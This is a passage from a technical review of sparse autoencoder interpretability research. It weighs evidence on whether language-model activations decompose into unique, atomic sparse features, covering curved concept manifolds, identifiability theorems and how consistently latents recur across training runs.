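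Both descriptions leave out part of the structure. The principal components don't show that the points form a circle, since a filled disc can have the same covariance matrix. Neither coordinate means much alone, because the first coordinate is zero at both the top and the bottom of the circle. The latents are easier to label, since each responds to a range of angles, but a list of eight labels doesn't show that the eighth latent is next to the first, or that all eight describe one quantity. The number of latents reflects the dictionary size and the penalty rather than any property of the circle. When only one latent is active, its coefficient is the same for points at equal angles on either side of its direction, so the coefficient can't distinguish them.

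If the concept took only eight values, one at each latent's direction, the latents would describe it better than PCA, because they would be exact and PCA would not show the gaps between the values. So it matters whether a model uses the space between the weekdays.

### Seven spokes

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that it does. In Mistral 7B, adding "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

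Gupta and colleagues then gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same size along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

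When a prompt was less definite about the day, the activation mostly moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the circle, so uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Changing the activation's position at an early layer had little effect on later layers when it was near a weekday and a large effect when it was between weekdays, as one would expect from seven separate states. The model's scores for weekday names as the next word explain a substantial part, but not all, of this last pattern.

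These results weaken the weekdays as a counterexample. One latent per day, with a coefficient for the position along its spoke, would describe seven spokes well. The spokes would also be reducible under the exact definition of Engels and colleagues, because each day can be split off as a one-dimensional part that is never active with the others. The latents would leave out only how the days are arranged. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

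A circular arrangement also doesn't mean that a model calculates by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The answer was available after layer 18, but a circle of months appeared at the final token only in layers 22 to 25.

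Feucht and colleagues studied a different model from Engels and colleagues, so the results don't strictly conflict. The earlier experiment showed that the plane carries information about which day the question names, and the model could still use ordinary addition later. The addition also turned out to involve more than one dimension. Llama represents the sum n by pairs of numbers, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for periods T such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute them. Changing these pairs shifted the answers as predicted, although the researchers had to make the pairs ten times their usual size.

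### A curve that a model computes with

The clearest case of a model using a curved representation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

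Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. In a sparse dictionary of 10 million latents, ten tracked the count, each over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Two were usually active at once, and together the ten reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks near their own directions. A linear readout also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear readout is poor evidence that a quantity lies along a single line.

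The model's attention heads, the parts that compare information at different tokens, make use of the curve. They score pairs of tokens with dot products. In a simplified version, a head compares the count i, stored as (cos ωi, sin ωi), with the line width k, stored in the same way. If the head first rotates the width by an angle δ, the dot product is

cos(ω(k − i) − δ)

The dot product is largest when k − i = δ/ω, so the head detects a fixed number of remaining characters at any line width. If i and k were each represented along a straight line through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which doesn't peak at a particular value of k − i.

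The model's weights fit this explanation. Before the rotation, the directions for count and width had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. Inside the relevant head, the similarities were close to 1 for pairs separated by a small offset. Several heads used different offsets, and together they gave a finer estimate of the remaining space.

Experiments on the activations were consistent with this. Removing the leading components of the curve strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count changed whether the model started a new line.

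This is strong evidence because the weights and the interventions support the same mechanism, but it comes from one task in one model, and the researchers knew which quantity to look for. The latents helped them find it, and Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, though they say the latents impose a "complexity tax" by breaking the mechanism into many small interactions. The result matters for the premise because the heads compare positions on two curves. A single latent covers only part of a curve, so it cannot be the variable they compare.

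### How SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how SAEs usually represent such shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly in more dimensions. In what they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the whole shape, much as two principal components span the plane of a circle. In shattering, different latents cover separate regions of the shape. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges are active, and no small group accounts for the shape.

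The first experiment used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. The outcome therefore depends on the number of active latents, which researchers usually choose without knowing the shapes in the data.

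Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. They varied the dictionary size, allowed 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, age, colour and weekday, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the concept's dimensions, so on average these SAEs diluted the concepts.

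Some of this division may not be arbitrary. When the inputs were years, many latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. The last digit is a meaningful property, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses a period of ten in its arithmetic. A code of decade and last digit may be closer to what the model uses than a position on a smooth curve of years.

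Finding which latents belong together is also harder than the weekday circle suggested. Two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, in which case grouping by similar directions will separate them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to data on which latents were on or off. It estimates how strongly each pair tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. In a test on the three best latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the concepts well, while similarity of direction did not. However, the test used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training as a workaround. Their method also found a new group, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

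### Whether curves use up the dictionary

If an SAE can keep reducing its loss by dividing a common curve more finely, it may use latents there that could have represented rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this as dividing N latents among features. The ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and its loss falls as n^−β when it is given n latents.

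If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For instance, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and its loss fell slowly, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

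Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions and measured a β of about 0.05. The loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional shape, enough for a positive and a negative latent along each axis. Varying the distance is more realistic, since the weekday circle also varies in intensity.

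The plateau offers only limited reassurance, because the encoder may be causing it. With ideal codes, extra directions would lower the L1 penalty at every distance from the centre. But a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so if it responds to a narrow range of angles for weak activations, it responds to a wider range for strong ones. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK, which largely avoids this problem because it chooses latents by comparing them with one another. The dilution in Llama also fits poorly with the idea that SAEs use only 2d latents.

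Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. Their rough estimate of α from public SAEs for Gemma 2 seems to contain an error. The latents' frequencies fell as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula sets the power equal to −(1+α), which makes α negative and suggests the harmless case. This is weak evidence, because the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features. Few of the Gemma latents they examined had a near-identical neighbour, which is mild evidence against very fine division.

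### Whether activations are sums at all

Curved concepts challenge the idea that each concept is a single direction, but they could still add together. Gupta and colleagues' weekday data provide a good test of this. They took 16-token web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. The same weekday's position varied widely between excerpts, and its typical distance from its average was 0.65 times the circle's radius. After they subtracted each excerpt's average across its seven versions, the typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius.

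In squared terms, about seven-eighths of the variation was a shift that all seven days shared, as we would expect if an activation is the sum of a part for the context and a part for the day. The remaining variation may not fit such a sum. Contexts also changed the size of the circle somewhat, which means the two parts interact. The test covers only one plane and one concept.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues for a larger role for interactions. Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from weighted sums and products of its latents. The second network reduced the error by 23.4%, but the weighted sums contributed 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. Most of the improvement therefore shows that the original SAE was a poor linear reconstruction, and is not evidence about whether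 activations are sums.

Claflin also trained all the parts together, which reduced the error by 41.3%, but that network again included extra linear terms. In a separate test, one of the new units had a non-additive effect on the model's use of formal and emotional words (p = 0.027). Claflin had picked this unit because it was the most sensitive of 7,500 to formality and emotion, so the result is suggestive at best.

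Products of features are ambiguous evidence that activations are non-additive. If a model adds a vector v only when features A and B are both present, the activation contains a product of A and B. But the activation is also a sum if we count "A and B together" as a third feature with direction v. Reconstruction can't distinguish between these descriptions. I see no sound evidence yet in these experiments that a large share of a language model's activations is non-additive.

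### Subspaces in place of directions

One reply is to restate the linear hypothesis. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of the form

x = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + …

where each Vᵢ has a few columns and zᵢ is a short list of coordinates. If every Vᵢ has one column, this is the original hypothesis. A defender of the original could answer that the circle already fits it, with cos θ and sin θ as two features. But these two features would nearly always be active together, and any rotation of the axes would give an equally good pair. Calling the plane one feature avoids an arbitrary choice.

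Another approach is to build dictionaries from groups of latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into blocks and limits how many can be active, but allows any coefficients within an active block. A single block can then represent a whole colour circle, as *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains. On artificial mixtures of known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. These data fit the method's assumptions exactly, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. In the image model DINOv3, blocks also gave a shorter total description of the activations than single directions did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

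Dalili and Mahdavi tested groups of latents on GPT-2, using 4,096 groups of six with 20 groups active at a time. They compared them with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions and active coefficients. They tried to predict which member of a family, such as which weekday or colour, a text mentioned, using at most six latents. Accuracy was 86.2% with one group and 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE. The groups preserved slightly less of GPT-2's predictive performance than the ordinary SAEs did (98.7% against 99.7%), and written descriptions predicted their activity less well (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%).

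Groups can also affect outputs. In Mistral 7B, removing the subspace of a group that responded to months lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control subspaces hardly changed it. But a group, like a latent, can mix several concepts. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons.

These replies keep the sparse sum but drop the assumption that each part is a single direction. Fel and colleagues treat each block's subspace as the unit, because rotating the axes within it doesn't change the reconstruction. The new hypothesis also needs a limit on the size of the subspaces, because a single block with as many dimensions as the layer could reconstruct every activation. Irreducibility and description length can provide this limit, but both are judged from the activations, not from what the model does with them.

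The original premise may be a good approximation for concepts that are either present or absent, and perhaps for the weekdays. It fails for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because even a complete and accurately labelled list of single latents would omit the quantity that the attention heads compare.

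## Whether the sparse dictionary is unique

The second premise of the strongest claim is that only one sparse decomposition exists. Even if every activation is a sparse sum of directions or small subspaces, a list of them describes the model only if no other list fits equally well. The premise requires that a vector has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and that only one dictionary gives sparse codes to all the activations. Mathematicians have proved both under certain assumptions, but trained SAEs may not meet them, so researchers have also tested uniqueness directly by training the same SAE from different seeds and comparing the latents.

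### When a vector has only one sparse code

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k non-zero entries each. Suppose Dz = Dz′ for two such codes. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the codes differed, 2k or fewer directions would be dependent, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, if 2k or fewer directions are dependent, a weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two such codes for one vector.

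A dictionary with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1) has a spark of 3, because no two of them are parallel but d₂ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. The spark is greater than 2, so codes with one active direction are unique. Codes with two active directions are not, because uniqueness would require a spark above 4. For example, the vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. An L1 penalty would favour d₁ + d₂, because its coefficients add up to 2 instead of 2.4. TopK with k = 2 allows either code.

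In d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a dictionary that reaches this limit has unique codes for up to 384 active latents, far more than the 64 or so that researchers typically use. Randomly chosen directions reach the limit, so a dictionary made of them would meet the spark condition at typical sparsity levels.

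Sparse codes are less likely to be unique with learned dictionaries than with random ones. An ordinary SAE can't use negative coefficients, so it often learns pairs of nearly opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists these pairs among the obstacles to uniqueness. An exactly opposite pair, *a* and −*a*, has a spark of 2. Because coefficients can't be negative, *a* still has only one code with a single active latent, but if two latents can be active, the codes (1, 0) and (2, 1) both reconstruct it.

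The spark also ignores directions that are almost dependent. Two directions 5° apart are independent, yet replacing one with the other changes the reconstruction by less than a tenth of its length. An SAE with a larger error than that can't reliably distinguish them. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with this by requiring that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. If δ is small, two sparse codes with nearly the same reconstruction must be nearly the same code. Checking this for every combination of latents would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that arise from the codes of actual data.

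### When the data have only one sparse dictionary

A dictionary can give every vector a unique code without being the only dictionary that fits. Suppose a network has two sources, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active on every input, with coefficients between 1 and 2. The directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) also rebuild every activation with non-negative coefficients, and each activation has exactly one code in either dictionary. The L1 penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary, since the coefficients for (1.5, 1.5) add up to 2.24 with the new directions and 3 with the sources. Sparsity could identify the sources only if each were sometimes inactive.

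So a unique dictionary requires varied data. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, restate a theorem that makes this precise. For m directions with k active, there is a set of

k · C(m, k)²

sparse codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m, that determines the dictionary. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both rebuild the resulting vectors exactly with k active directions, they are the same up to order and scale. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ codes, which no dataset could contain. Fortunately, far fewer can be enough. In a small test with 16 known directions and three active, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly from 50,000 examples.

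Song and colleagues argue that TopK training brings an SAE closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because it fixes the number of active latents and minimizes reconstruction error. But the theorem requires zero error, which SAEs for language models don't reach. It also applies only when the dictionaries being compared have the same size and sparsity.

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues allows both to vary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K out of M atoms, with non-negative coefficients, and that the atoms satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K entries. They also assume richness: every set of K atoms must occur together, with coefficients that vary too freely to fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. Suppose another dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly and satisfies the same kind of isometry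 condition. Their Theorem 1 implies that it must consist of the same atoms if any of the following is true:

- it has M directions and uses at most K at a time;
- it uses fewer than K at a time;
- it has fewer than M directions and uses fewer than 2K at a time.

The directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ illustrate the last case. If only one is active at a time, M is 3 and K is 1. A smaller dictionary of d₁ and d₃ can also reconstruct all the data, but it must use two directions to represent d₂, which is twice K.

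The hardest part of the proof is showing that a dictionary using fewer than 2K directions at a time must have at least M in total. Peng and colleagues connect each atom to the competing directions that rebuild it, then use Hall's matching theorem to pair every atom with a different one of those directions. They verified their theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so any doubt about applying it to language models must concern its assumptions.

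Richness is probably the least realistic assumption. The earlier dictionary of colour-and-shape combinations, such as "blue square", used one active latent per object instead of K = 2. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because richness would require some objects to be blue and red at once. Many properties in language also exclude each other. For example, a noun is normally either singular or plural.

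Properties that imply each other cause a different problem. Suppose a model has a direction a for "dog" and a direction g for "greyhound", and the dog atom is active whenever the greyhound atom is. For any positive λ,

z₁a + z₂g = (z₁ + λz₂)a + z₂(g − λa)

so the greyhound direction can be g or g − λa (scaled to length one). Peng and colleagues point out that the latents are active on exactly the same inputs either way. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to label them. It matters more for someone who wants to add the greyhound direction to an activation, because g − λa also removes some of "dog".

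### What a smaller dictionary can recover

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and an SAE may well have fewer latents than that. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on an input, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents then recovers every atom for which

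pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovering an atom means having a latent whose direction is close to it and, for a suitable threshold, a latent that is active on nearly the same inputs.

The guarantee is weak for large dictionaries. If the probability of the ith most common atom falls as i^−α, with α above 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to m^(1−1/α), where m is the number of latents. With α = 1.5 and 131,072 latents, this is about 51 times an unknown constant. If α is 1 or less and most atoms are missing from the dictionary, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents below 1 for latents in Gemma 2, though the frequencies of atoms could fall faster than those of latents. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the proof, rather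 than SAEs themselves, may be the reason the guarantee is weak.

Its assumptions are a more serious concern:

| Assumption | Why it may fail in a language model |
|---|---|
| Every activation is an exact sum of K atoms | Some concepts form curves, and the number of active features probably varies between texts |
| No atom always accompanies another | "Greyhound" implies "dog" (a further theorem covers simple hierarchies of this kind) |
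| The SAE allows K active latents | Nobody knows K |
| The error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible | Gradient descent comes with no such guarantee |

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models and found that many latents persisted across dictionary sizes and datasets. They suggest testing the predictions next on activations inside language models.

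### Why an encoder can miss the best code

Even with the correct dictionary, an SAE with a simple encoder can miss the best code. In two dimensions, a ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line. For the same d₁, d₂ and d₃, the codes with the lowest L1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) use only d₁ and only d₃, so the latent for d₂ should be inactive at both points. It must then be inactive halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), because the inactive side of a line contains the whole segment between any two of its points. But the best code there is 0.125d₁ + 0.625d₂, whose coefficients sum to 0.75. The SAE can still reconstruct the point as 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₃, whose coefficients sum to 1. Both codes reconstruct the point perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

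Classical sparse coding avoids this by running a separate search for each input. Nelson and colleagues tried a compromise, an encoder that revises its code over five steps. On artificial data, runs with different seeds produced nearly identical dictionaries and codes. On activations from Pythia-160M, the new encoder and two other design changes together reduced the squared error from 0.166, for an ordinary TopK SAE, to 0.148, but the results of different runs were slightly less similar than before. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is now the main obstacle, since the encoder is flexible enough to find better codes.

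Their experiments also show that similar dictionaries can produce different codes. When they paired the latents of two ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of all the latents active on a token in either run, 40% were active in both. Each run had 40 active latents per token, so about 23 were shared. The encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the overlap was only 35% when a slower search algorithm replaced it and the dictionaries stayed the same. Allowing negative coefficients, which removes the need for opposite pairs, raised the encoder's overlap to 63%.

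Even if the sparse decomposition is unique in theory, the training result may depend on the scale of the activations. If x = Dz, then Tx = (TD)z for any invertible matrix T, so stretching the activation space leaves an exact sparse code unchanged. But the squared error then gives more weight to the stretched directions. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tested this on artificial data, stretching some directions 100 times as much as others. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.51 to the true ones. Removing the stretch before training raised this to 0.91.

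### How much two training runs agree

The most direct test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice, changing only the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with several language models, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never reach 0.7, but the threshold is still lenient because it allows an angle of about 45°.

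Only 30% of the 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs, compared with 42% of the 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the unshared latents still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.1.

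Paulo and Belrose then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, so some latents must be much more reproducible than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

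Song and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic because well-chosen settings can make runs agree much better. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and report a consistency of 0.80. This is the average similarity of paired decoder directions, so it doesn't give the proportion of latents that match. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.8, or four-fifths of the pairs could be identical and the rest perpendicular.

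The studies' results still conflict after allowing for this difference, because 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their SAEs were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose trained for the same model, and used activations from a different place in it. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Their result is good evidence that SAEs can agree closely, but it doesn't reliably indicate how closely SAEs tuned only for reconstruction would agree.

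The studies disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Delisle and Tan on Pythia-160M. Rarely active latents may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many of them, which lowered the average, whereas Delisle and Tan counted only latents that were active reasonably often.

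Similarity also varies with frequency within a dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, it averaged 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for the plan to check every feature for safety, because a dangerous feature could easily be rare.

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost as well as one trained on far more data, yet learn mostly different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstructions were only modestly worse than the reference SAE's. But for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents had a close match in the reference, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens. They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data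 from the same source eventually learn the same latents if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If either condition fails, more data can't make up for it.

### Latents that recur and latents that do not

Identifying which latents recur reliably requires more than two runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a decoder direction at least 0.7 similar to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of those runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

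Stable latents contributed much more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than unstable ones. They were also active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Unstable latents were also more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

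To check whether stable latents reflect the training method rather than the model, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable. Stability therefore helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which common scores for descriptions fail to do. But later layers may not use a stable latent, as the giraffe example showed.

The instability doesn't seem to be a result of stopping too early. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the proportion of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. It also varied with the type of SAE:

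| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

An L1 penalty gives much more stable dictionaries, but the ReLU SAE trained with it explains slightly less variance with 91 active latents than the TopK SAE does with 32. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by collecting the latents that recurred most often across several runs and using them to initialize a new TopK SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE.

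Even unstable latents share some structure across runs. A classifier trained to recognize their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on other runs, so these directions must come from similar regions of activation space. Unstable latents also occupied a smaller subspace, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable latents. The leading directions of this subspace in one run accounted well for the unstable latents in another. This result is weaker than it sounds, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length.

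Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different directions within the same subspace. The spark explains why this could happen. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if a plane contains many features and several can be active at once, sparse codes within it aren't unique. In their simulation, directions confined to a plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, while the others reappeared almost every time. They say this is one possible mechanism and may not account for every unstable latent. The curved concepts of the previous section would be natural candidates for it, since many sets of latents can cover a curve equally well.

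The uniqueness premise is therefore false for whole dictionaries, at least as researchers currently train them. A weaker version has good support. In GPT-2, about half of a TopK dictionary is nearly the same in every run, and this half accounts for most of the reconstruction.

### When one component dominates

In several of the ten language models they tested, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged predictions had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Four other models gave similar results. This is surprising because one might expect the model's activations to determine the most important latents most strongly, which would make them the most reproducible.

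The cause was the first principal component, which dominates because a few tokens have extremely large values, called massive activations. In the middle layers of the ten models, this component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The larger its share, the fewer of the top 50 latents recurred (a correlation of −0.93). In the two Gemma models, where its share was smallest, 87% and 92% of these latents recurred.

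As shown earlier, two latents that lean away from the component on opposite sides can replace a single latent along it under TopK, whereas the L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. Different TopK runs can also learn different pairs. Take activations of the form (a, 0, 0), with a positive. One run might use the latents (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with coefficient a, so that their sideways parts cancel. Another might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both pairs reconstruct the activations exactly, but each latent in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each latent in the other. Infinitely many such pairs work equally well under TopK.

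The example also explains why these latents appear so important. If the two latents lie at an angle θ from the component, removing one of them leaves a squared error of a²/(4cos²θ). At 80°, this is 8.3a², compared with only a² for removing both, because nothing cancels the sideways part of the remaining latent. Delisle and Tan confirmed this explanation in four models. They removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents, one latent at a time, which left the first component intact but still caused 88% to 100% of the original damage. A large ablation effect can therefore be weak evidence of what the model itself uses.

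The latents that together reconstructed the first component were only about 1% of those in use, but in the most affected models they made up most of the top 50. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility were weakly correlated in the expected direction. The ablation method also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's non-zero values in GPT-2 with other typical values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 recurred. With the same change in Pythia-1.4B, still only 27.5% recurred.

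The L1 penalty that raised the recurrence of GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% did not work quite as the simple example suggests. The number of latents moderately aligned with the first component rose from 65 to about 1,300, and the share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. L1 seems to have removed the arbitrary variation between runs without assigning the component to a single latent. This is plausibly because L1 also favours directions along common sums, and on many tokens the activation is a sum of the first component and something else.

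Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards deals with the cause more directly. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Removing the component also frees latents to represent the rest of the activation, since on tokens with massive activations an ordinary SAE could use about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the component. For an SAE that is already trained, excluding latents from the ranking if their squared similarity to the component is at least 0.01 works almost as well. This excludes fewer than 4% of the latents in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

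Neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole unique. Removing the first component barely changed the share of all latents that recurred in another run, which was between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the latents that seemed most important differed so much between runs, but most of the disagreement involves other latents.

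## Whether latents are the smallest units

Most of the seed studies compared dictionaries of the same size. When the sizes differ, the larger dictionary often has several specific latents where the smaller one has a single general latent. This creates a different problem, because the third premise of the strongest claim is that the elements of the decomposition can't be divided further and that SAE training finds them. If that is right, it should be possible to say which dictionary contains these elements.

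*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no member is a combination of other units). The paper argues that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic. Its evidence for incompleteness is stronger.

### Splitting and absorption

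Bricken and colleagues found that latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, split as the dictionary grew. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on all such text. With 4,096 latents, there were three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. They saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that the strings it responded to most strongly decoded to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more base64 latents.

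These distinctions have some effect on the model's predictions. After a digit, for example, the model predicts something other than a digit, because two digits in a row would have formed a single token. But splitting does not always produce a neat tree, since some latents in the larger dictionaries combined parts of several latents from the smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries only summarise.

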